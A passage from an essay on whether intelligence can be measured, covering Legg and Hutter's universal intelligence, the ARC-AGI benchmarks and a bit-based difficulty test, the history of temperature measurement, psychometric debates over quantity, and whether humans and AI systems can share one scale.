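An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for chess, a program for the game could be only a few bits long, while another machine would need a long program. Any reference machine can simulate any other by running a translating program, so their complexity values differ by at most the length of such a program. But even a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

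Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, and agents A and B earn the following rewards in them.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

With the first pair of weights, A's score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and A is more intelligent than B. With the weights swapped, B is more intelligent than A, although neither agent has changed.

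Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the definition does not guarantee that the effect is minor. They described an environment in which whichever button AIXI would press first ends all rewards forever, while any other button brings the full reward. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the total weight. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with another button scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any program that chooses actions, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

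The weights matter because no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved this for the set of all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, one environment rewards the first agent for the difference and another rewards the second.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would choose them for a real test. But researchers have not found a principle for identifying the natural ones. One attempt, based on how easily machines can imitate each other, failed because the calculation it required has no solution. Another would allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to success in decisions but rejects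 the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is little reason to favour simple environments.

The objection is strongest against comparisons between agents with different strengths, like A and B. A machine that outperformed the best people at every task people care about would rank above them however those tasks were weighted, and the definitions of superintelligence by Bostrom and by Genewein and colleagues come close to requiring such performance. Present AI systems are more like A and B, since they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Limiting the comparison to tasks that people care about also gives up Legg and Hutter's goal of a measure that does not depend on the interests of any one species.

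Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, doubts that ordinary numbers suit intelligence. An agent could spend eternity designing others, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than their designer. If every improvement were worth at least one point, these agents would eventually outscore their designer. Alexander sees no reason why they must, and instead uses ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity, to rank idealised agents that do nothing but prove theorems. An agent that knows another's program and knows that the other is truthful always ranks higher than the other. Alexander considers this evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, since such an agent could not design a more intelligent successor that it fully understood and trusted. But these agents have unlimited time. In practice, a chess program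 beats its programmer, even though the programmer could work out its every move given unlimited time.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter's measure favours agents that learn quickly from experience, but it ignores how much computing power they use. Legg and Hutter argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The AI researcher François Chollet gave efficiency a larger role. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than as skill at any particular task (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Two people may play a piano piece equally well, but if one practised it for a week and the other for five years, the first acquired the skill far more efficiently.

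Chollet introduced a test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules.

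These tests keep Chollet's emphasis on new problems and few examples, but they score only the share of tasks solved, not how much practice a system had beforehand. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether ARC-AGI-1 was still a suitable test of intelligence after OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on it. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a version of o3 that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

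The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had already trained on many similar tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. In one task where numbers stood for colours, Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. If such training is common, high scores partly reflect practice, which makes them weaker evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition.

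### ARC-AGI-3, from March to November 2026

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had expressed hope that the benchmark's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. Each task is a small grid game without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and an AI system needs *a* actions, the system's score is (*h*/*a*)². A system that needs twice as many actions as the standard gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

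Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The standard for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. So the foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that any one person could solve them all.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, on the standard setup. Every model in that setup receives the same short prompt and no *harness*, which is software that gives a model extra instructions, tools or memory. The foundation excludes harnesses from its official results because their builders can put their own knowledge of the games into them. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

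In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to Mowshowitz. ARC Prize verified the result, but the setup had been adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted run shows what Astra can do under conditions that suit it, but only the standard results allow a comparison between the two models. The best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, which shows how fast the gap to the human standard is closing.

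None of these scores could show that a system exceeds the best humans. A system can earn extra credit on levels where it beats the standard, but its total cannot exceed 100%. If it finished every level in half as many actions as the best human player, it would score the same 100% as a system that only matched the median. The foundation designed the test to measure how far AI falls short of people, and the test works well for that. The score also counts only actions in the game, so a system could reason for an hour before each move without penalty.

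### Difficulty in bits

People determine the difficulty and the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. Hernández-Orallo (2026) objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the theory behind the ARC tests "plays no operative role" in them, because their designers make most tasks by hand and judge difficulty by how well people do. Hernández-Orallo's own test, from October 2026, calculates an item's difficulty before any person or AI system has solved it.

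The items ask the test-taker to continue a sequence, which requires finding the rule behind it. One way to find a rule is to try every possible program, giving short programs more time than long ones. The computer scientist Leonid Levin showed that such a search finds a program with a length of *ℓ* bits and a running time of *τ* steps after about 2^*ℓ* × *τ* steps. Taking the logarithm gives

difficulty = *ℓ* + log₂ *τ*,

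which is a number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the search.

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built an earlier test on this idea in 1998, with sequences such as *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*. They measured the length of each rule on a very simple computer with no information about the world, so a list of the planets would have counted as almost random. The new test uses a language model as the reference machine and ordinary English phrases as programs. A phrase's length depends on the probability the model assigns it given the sequence. A phrase with a probability of one in 2ⁿ counts as *n* bits long, so familiar ideas have short descriptions. The test builds and measures each item in four steps.

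1. A language model invents a rule. For one item, it chose to alternate between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday*, and so on.
2. A language model follows the rule several times to check that it always produces the same sequence.
3. The test looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The sequence *a, b, b, c, c* is unacceptable, because the next letter is *c* if each letter appears once more than the one before, and *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. Showing more terms usually makes the rivals too costly. The Michelin item needed 13 terms, ending in *bitter, thursday, 2 stars*.
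4. The reference model sees these terms along with various hints, and the test records the cheapest hint that leads to a correct continuation. Without a hint, the model returned to *sweet* after *bitter*, because it had seen only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" also failed, but "5 basic tastes" worked and the model continued with *umami*. This hint cost 31.6 bits. The model needed 1,184 tokens (short pieces of text) to reach the answer, and log₂ 1,184 is 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

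The AI systems being tested see only the 13 terms and have to give the next five. On this item, 12 systems made three attempts each, and 14 of the 36 attempts were correct. A weak model can set problems that stronger models get wrong because only the weak model receives a hint. Item response theory, by contrast, cannot be used to estimate how hard an item is until someone has solved it.

### What the test found

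The procedure generated 151 items, of which 107 gave consistent sequences and 71 had no simple rival rule. Of them, 51 counted as certified because the main reference model, the fairly small Qwen3-14B, continued the sequence correctly, either with a hint or without one.

Across these 51 items, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that every step up in difficulty reduced the success rate. The 12 systems together answered 82% of attempts correctly on items below 50 bits, 45% between 100 and 150 bits, and 10% above 190 bits. Hernández-Orallo defined a system's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Ability measured this way had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten systems that the index also covers. This agreement is notable because the index combines scores on human-designed tests, while a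 formula sets the difficulty of these items.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a curve fitted to its results, its chance of success falls below one third at about 190 bits and keeps falling up to the hardest item, at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two points its "supraintelligence window". Only ten items lie in it. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at these items. It solved two of the ten on most attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56% for the share of such items it would solve on most attempts. None of the six strongest systems solved any of seven of the ten items on most attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released later and were not tested.

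Hernández-Orallo also suggests that bits of ability form a ratio scale, because abilities measured with different reference models are nearly proportional, as lengths in feet and metres are. For example, abilities measured with the smaller Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. If this holds up, a system with an ability of 140 bits could be called twice as able as one with 70. But few people would mean this by "twice as intelligent", since a search of 140 bits takes 2⁷⁰ times as many steps as one of 70 bits.

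### Limits of the test

A much simpler measure predicts success almost as well. The improbability of the visible terms under the reference model correlates with success at −0.68, and calculating it requires no search for hints and no theory of how hard a rule is to find. With 51 items, the difference between −0.68 and −0.79 could be due to chance. Leaving the running time out of the difficulty formula also hardly changes the result, giving −0.78. The data therefore show that longer and less predictable descriptions go with failure, but not yet that Levin's formula is the right way to measure difficulty.

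The choice of reference machine also matters, as Leike and Hutter would expect. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.72 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning as the reference model, which certified 38 items, and −0.53 with Qwen3-8B, which certified 32. All three reference models ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, so the choice did less harm here than Leike and Hutter proved it could. But these models were probably trained on much of the same text, and one trained on different text might produce a different ranking.

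This dependence is most serious for the hardest items, because Qwen3-14B alone certified all ten items above 190 bits. Two of them probably have such high figures because of gaps in Qwen3-14B's knowledge. One involves the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, and Qwen3-14B succeeded only with a description that listed them. The six strongest systems solved both items on most attempts. Every difficulty figure is an upper limit, because a longer search might find hints that take fewer bits.

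The formula can also rate a hard item as easy. Suppose a rule applies a standard scrambling function, like those used to protect passwords, to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule takes one line to state and little time to run, but the scrambled terms reveal almost nothing about it. The test included no such items because its reference models cannot calculate these functions. A more powerful reference model might allow them.

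All the items are sequences, mostly based on English words and Western culture. Continuing a sequence does not require choosing a goal, running an experiment or persuading anyone, so success is limited evidence of those abilities. Legg and Hutter had made a similar criticism of the 1998 test, in which nothing the test-taker does changes the next problem. ARC-AGI-3 is better in this respect, because the players' actions determine what they see next. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games.

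People took the 1998 test, with results that Legg and Hutter describe as intuitively reasonable, but Hernández-Orallo tested no humans on the new items, and nobody knows how they would do. "Supraintelligence" therefore refers only to problems that the AI systems in the study mostly failed, some of which might be easy for a person who enjoys puzzles.

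## Temperature: a quantity measured before it was explained

People measured temperature long before anyone could explain it. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) dates the first thermoscopes to the late 1500s, and thermometers filled with liquid or air to the 1600s and 1700s. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules won general acceptance only in the second half of the nineteenth century. Those who think researchers can measure intelligence before understanding it can cite temperature as a precedent.

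Hasok Chang examined this history in the book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, recounts that even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers because the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Experimenters found by trial and error, without the modern theory of how bubbles form, that steam at a fixed pressure had a steadier temperature than boiling water, so they used steam as their standard.

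### Three thermometers in one bath

A thermoscope has no scale and shows only which of two things is hotter. To make a thermometer, one marks 0 where water freezes and 100 at the steam point and divides the space between them into equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives the readings of three such thermometers under the same conditions.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
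|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three instruments put the temperatures in the same order, so any of them would do as a thermoscope, but the spacing between temperatures differs from one instrument to another. In the middle row, the mercury has risen exactly halfway from its freezing-point mark to its boiling-point mark, while the water has risen only about a quarter of the way.

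Testing which liquid expands evenly with temperature is circular. An experimenter cannot observe temperature directly and has to infer it from the height of the liquid, using a law that relates the two. To check that law, the experimenter would already have to know the temperature, which only a trustworthy thermometer could provide.

Epoch AI's index raises the same difficulty, because nobody has a separate measure of capability with which to check its S-shaped curve.

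A strict operationalist would say that mercury, alcohol and water thermometers measure three different quantities. The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people chose one as the standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Anyone who believes that temperature is a single real property has to explain how to test whether a liquid expands evenly without already having a reliable thermometer.

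De Luc tried to calculate the true temperature of a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton argued that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder. Both men believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and they could not settle the disagreement without a thermometer they both trusted.

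### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass did not. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

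Regnault's reasoning assumes only that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, and a user who has only one cannot tell whether it is the wrong one. Agreement among air thermometers does not prove that they are right, because they could all be wrong in the same way, and Regnault did not show that air expands evenly. If mercury thermometers had also agreed with each other, but not with air thermometers, his test would have given no reason to prefer either type.

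Regnault had shown that mercury thermometers were faulty, but he still used them inside the better thermometer he built, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air and mercury is reliable enough at moderate temperatures.

AI researchers could test benchmarks the same way. A model should score about the same on two versions of a mathematics benchmark that have different questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the scores differ widely, at least one version is a poor measure of mathematical ability. If the scores match, both may still reflect something else, such as practice with that style of question.

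### Wedgwood's clay

Mercury boils at about 357°C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed another way to measure such heat. In 1782 he presented an instrument that relied on clay shrinking when fired. Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* describes how he made small clay cylinders half an inch across, fired one, let it cool, and slid it along a channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches. The more the clay had shrunk, the further it went. He divided the channel into 240 degrees, with zero at red heat. Gold melted at 32 degrees on this scale, when a cylinder had shrunk by about 5%.

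To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, Wedgwood needed something he could measure both below red heat, where mercury thermometers worked, and above it, where the clay did. He chose a block of silver and measured its expansion with a separate gauge. Each division on this gauge corresponded to 20.25 degrees Fahrenheit between 50°F and the boiling point of water, and to 20 degrees between 50°F and the boiling point of mercury. The two figures agreed only because Wedgwood believed that mercury boiled at 600°F, but their agreement seemed to confirm that silver expands evenly. With the modern boiling point of about 675°F, the second figure would have been nearly 23 degrees.

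He then heated silver and clay together and concluded that one of his degrees was worth 130°F, with his zero at about 1,077°F. The melting point of gold was therefore

1,077 + 32 × 130 = 5,237°F,

compared with about 1,947°F today. The error grew further up the scale. Cast iron, at 130 on the clay scale, came out at 17,977°F, and modern figures are around 2,150°F.

Clay does not shrink evenly as it gets hotter, and it shrinks more if the firing lasts longer. Chaldecott points out that nobody at the time could have tested Wedgwood's theory decisively, because there was no other way to measure such temperatures. Wedgwood even got the order of some results wrong, putting copper at 27 and silver at 28, although copper melts at a higher temperature. His own best trial had put copper at 32 or 33, but he preferred the lower figure from tests at the London Mint.

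The instrument was still useful. Embleton quotes Wedgwood's report that it had met his expectations in his factories. A potter could repeat a successful firing by making another cylinder shrink by the same amount, without knowing the temperature in Fahrenheit.

### How other methods replaced the clay

Later experimenters estimated high temperatures from the expansion of platinum, the pressure of hot air, the amount of ice that a hot object melted, or the time it took to cool. Each method relied on an assumption that nobody had verified at such heat, such as that platinum expands evenly. According to the NYU notes, Chang concludes that every one of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their advantage was that their results roughly agreed. Estimates of gold's melting point ranged from 1,301 to 2,590°F, all at least 2,600 degrees below Wedgwood's figure.

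Agreement between methods is good evidence if they would go wrong for different reasons. Errors in the assumptions about platinum and melting ice have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if both led to the same wrong answer. A better conversion of Wedgwood's clay readings also put the melting point of gold at 2,518°F, within the range of the other methods.

In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F with a mercury thermometer, not realising that the mercury had frozen. A century later, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical one and six filled with alcohol. Their readings were all within half a degree of −40.5°C.

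Chang draws two conditions from these cases for extending a scale into a new range.

- *Conformity*: if the concept already has a meaning in the new range, the new measure must fit it. People knew that some fires were hotter than others long before they could put numbers on them, and a measure that often reversed that order would not be a measure of temperature.
- *Overlap*: where both the old and the new method work, their results must agree.

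Bridgman had also asked for overlap, but conformity assumes that a concept means more than the procedures used to measure it. Wedgwood's readings for copper and silver violated conformity, and his silver block linked the scales too weakly to satisfy overlap. Any scale that claims to measure intelligence beyond that of the best humans would have to meet both conditions.

### What Kelvin added

Regnault could show that air thermometers were consistent, but not that their degrees were equal steps of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines that Sadi Carnot had published in 1824. Carnot imagined a perfect engine that takes in heat at a hot place, does work, and gives off heat at a cold place. The share of heat it turns into work depends only on the two temperatures, whether the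 engine runs on steam, air or anything else.

In 1848 Thomson proposed that a degree should be the drop in temperature through which a unit of heat always does the same amount of work. Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that the engine turns some of the heat into work, and in 1854 he adopted a new definition:

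*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

Here *Q*₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature *T*₁, and *Q*₂ is the heat it gives off at *T*₂. If it takes in 500 joules and gives off 400, the hot place is 1.25 times as hot as the cold one. This puts temperature on a ratio scale. On the modern version of that scale, 60°C is about 1.1 times as hot as 30°C, rather than twice as hot.

The two definitions produce very different degrees. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer reads 200, the 1848 scale gives about 180 and the 1854 scale almost exactly 200. Both scales put hot and cold things in the same order, but only the theory could settle which temperature intervals were equal, and Thomson changed those intervals when he changed the theory.

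Nobody can build Carnot's engine, because it would need pistons without friction and perfect insulation. Thomson and Joule instead pushed gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but real gases usually cool a little, and the amount of cooling shows how far a gas thermometer is from the absolute scale. At 300°C, an air thermometer differed from the absolute scale by only about 0.4 degrees. Their calculation used air-thermometer readings as a first approximation, which later researchers could correct and use again. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to find and correct its own errors.

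None of this required an account of molecules, because thermodynamics relates heat, work and temperature without specifying what matter consists of. The history of temperature is therefore strong evidence that not every measurement needs a mechanistic theory. It is weaker evidence that measurement needs no theory at all, because without theory experimenters could rank temperatures and reject bad instruments, but could not show that each degree marked an equal difference in temperature.

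For intelligence, the closest equivalent would be a law that relates ability to the difficulty of problems and the resources needed to solve them, whatever is inside the solver. Like Carnot's engine, Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence describes an ideal that nobody can build and leaves the mechanism open. But engineers and physicists could test thermodynamics on real engines and gases. Universal intelligence has no comparable record of successful predictions, and its rankings change with the choice of reference machine.

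### Whether intelligence is like temperature

Some researchers take encouragement from this history. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, argue that psychologists can learn from it, and others note that no attribute in the history of science was "born quantitative". Joel Michell replies that temperature proves nothing about other attributes. It came in degrees and turned out to be a quantity, but other attributes that come in degrees may not be quantities. Minerals come in degrees of hardness, for example, but the Mohs scale geologists use to rank them is only ordinal.

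Regnault could also be confident that two thermometers in one bath were responding to the same property. Psychologists and AI researchers lack this advantage, because two tests given to the same person or AI system may draw on different abilities. Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers, because tests can correlate without any common cause, as Godfrey Thomson showed.

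Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argues that scientists must show that an attribute is a quantity, meaning that its levels add up as lengths do, before they devise a way to measure it. Michell accuses psychologists of skipping this first step and using Stanley Smith Stevens's definition of measurement to hide the omission. Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numbers to things according to a rule, which would include numbering bus routes.

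### A test for quantity

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test whether an attribute is a quantity without being able to measure it first. Their method, *conjoint measurement*, applies when two attributes together determine a third. Michell's example is performance on a task, which might depend on ability plus motivation. Three people, A, B and C, in increasing order of ability, do equivalent tasks at three levels of motivation. Suppose that two matches occur:

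1. A at level 2 performs as well as B at level 1. The step in motivation from 1 to 2 therefore makes up for the gap in ability between A and B.
2. C at level 2 performs as well as B at level 3. The step from 2 to 3 therefore equals the gap between B and C.

If ability and motivation are quantities that add together, the two steps in motivation must equal the two gaps in ability. A at level 3 must then perform as well as C at level 1. The experimenter only has to judge whether performances are equally good, and the prediction can fail, as in these invented scores:

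| Person | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Everyone scores higher with more motivation, and at every level of motivation C outscores B and B outscores A. Both matches also occur. But A scores 55 at level 3 and C scores 60 at level 1, so performance cannot depend on the sum of ability and motivation, whatever numbers we assign to them.

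Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer that researchers who use item response theory do test their assumptions, and often reject models that fit badly. These researchers cannot test the assumption that ability is a quantity on its own, but scientists always test hypotheses in combination. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that the simplest item response model, in which every question has the same discrimination and success depends only on ability minus difficulty, is a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error.

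They also deny that a real quantity must pass Michell's test. A question might tempt very intelligent people to look for a complicated answer, so they do worse on it than on a question most people find harder. Intelligence could still be a quantity, even though ability and difficulty did not simply add. Similarly, the invented scores might mean only that motivation helps some people more than others.

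Michell replied that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models, and that an experimenter who already accepts the other assumptions can test this one by itself. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) adds that a model's good fit shows little when test makers have discarded the questions that fitted badly.

Michell's most interesting objection is that removing error from ability tests would destroy their information about distance, whereas in most sciences better control of error makes measurements more precise. If luck and distraction disappeared, people would always solve the questions within their ability and always fail the rest. Their answers would then show who was more able but not by how much, because item response theory gets its distances from the way success becomes gradually less likely as questions get harder. AI systems are already fairly close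 to this all-or-nothing pattern on METR's software tasks, since they usually either succeed at a given task every time or fail every time.

The objection does not show that intelligence is merely ordinal. Medieval followers of Aristotle argued that heat could not be a quantity, because putting two hot bodies together does not make a hotter one. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi concludes that neither the older arguments of this kind nor Michell's give optimists about measurement a good reason to quit, because they need not accept Michell's description of the attribute they want to measure. But they still have to show that they can succeed.

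Michell thinks convincing evidence would need a psychological theory that explains why one question requires, say, exactly twice as much ability as another. Hernández-Orallo's formula for difficulty in bits is an attempt at something like this, though it concerns the search for a rule, not the solver's psychology.

AI systems may also be better subjects for conjoint measurement than people. Nobody can set a person's motivation to an exact level, but a tester can fix how much computing time a model gets and repeat the trial. With three models and three time limits, the tester could look for the two matches and check whether the third follows. If it did across many models and tasks, researchers would have evidence for equal steps of ability that a benchmark score alone cannot provide.

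## Whether humans and AI systems can share one scale

Even if a scale has equal steps for AI models, it must also work for people before it can be used to compare the two. A thermometer works for both soup and sea water because the mercury reaches the same height in each when they are equally warm. Test questions are less dependable, since a person and a language model may use different abilities to answer the same one.

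### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the construct it is meant to measure in the same way in every group compared. In one puzzle, a snail in a ten-metre well climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night. Most people have to reason to find out when it escapes, and good reasoners more often notice that it gets out on the eighth day, before it can slip back. A language model whose training data included the puzzle can recall the answer, in which case a model that reasons badly will do as well as one that reasons well.

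Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition that dates from 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*).

Here *X* is the score on a question, *ξ* is the test-taker's ability, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. The condition holds if test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. The snail puzzle fails this condition if people of average reasoning ability solve it 30% of the time and models of the same ability solve it 95% of the time.

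Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers fit an equation to each group's answers and compare the results:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*.

As in Spearman's equation, *λ* is the loading and *ε* is everything else that affects the score. The intercept *α* is the expected score at average ability, where *ξ* is zero. For people, *α* might be 0.3 and *λ* 0.2, so each standard deviation of ability adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. For models that have memorised the puzzle, *α* would be 0.95 and *λ* zero. If the loadings match but the intercepts differ, the same gain in ability raises scores equally in both groups. However, a person and a model with the same score may differ in ability.

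The clearest failures of invariance come from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models 29 such questionnaires. These include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one statement tend to reject its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some were related to behaviour in the opposite direction from the one expected.

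Ability tests should suffer less from this problem, because agreeing with everything doesn't raise a model's score. Strict invariance is also a demanding standard. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider it too restrictive and that surveys of people often fail it across populations. Some comparisons between people and AI can therefore still be useful when invariance fails, but researchers have to find out which questions cause the failure and how much they distort the result.

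### What an IQ score says about a language model

Test makers set the average IQ for each age group at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Language models can already score above the human average, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A model that scores 130 has answered the test's particular questions better than about 98% of the people in the comparison sample, and we can measure that performance without a theory of intelligence.

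If a language model scores 130 on an IQ test, we can't infer that it has the other abilities that usually accompany that score in a person. An employer can infer that a candidate with a high score will probably learn a new job quickly because psychologists have checked this in people, but someone would have to check it again for language models. Giving a model an IQ also requires an arbitrary choice of age group, since the same answers earn a ten-year-old a higher IQ than an adult.

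Sühr and colleagues compare such scores to the reading from a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. The analogy is somewhat unfair to language models, because they do solve problems, whereas a robot arm has nothing like a pulse. The score is better read as a real result whose wider meaning nobody has established.

Researchers could establish this by checking what the scores predict among models. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared results on two of the ARC tests with those on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the ARC tests did not necessarily do better with users. Users may vote for a pleasant style, though, so this is only weak evidence against the ARC tests.

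### A scale based on the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to make human and AI levels comparable by measuring each ability against everyone alive. If a proportion *p* of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

*L* = −log_B *p*.

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A model that can answer level 2 reasoning questions can answer reasoning questions that one person in a hundred can.

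No one has tested a fair sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated these proportions in four steps.

1. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS.
2. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 upwards, using published descriptions of each level.
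3. Other language models received the question, its answer, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate. They estimated the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, language and forgetting.
4. The researchers compared the estimates with the ratings and calculated a separate base for each ability.

To check the third step, they had language models predict the success rate of everyone who took a test from that of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.92 to 0.98, but the subgroups' unadjusted rates already correlated at about 0.95. The adjustment did reduce the average error from about 7 percentage points to 3 or 4. On TIMSS, which covers many countries and is the test most like an extrapolation to the whole world, the predictions correlated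 with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

The bases varied widely. The base was about 32 for volume, which reflects how much material a task involves, and about 5.1 for knowledge. On these figures, about one person in 33,000 (32³) can answer a level 3 question for volume, and about one in 3,500 (5.1⁵) can answer a level 5 question for knowledge, so reaching level 3 for volume is rarer than reaching level 5 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was about 1, so questions rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people. For social understanding, people did better on the questions rated as harder, perhaps because there were few of them.

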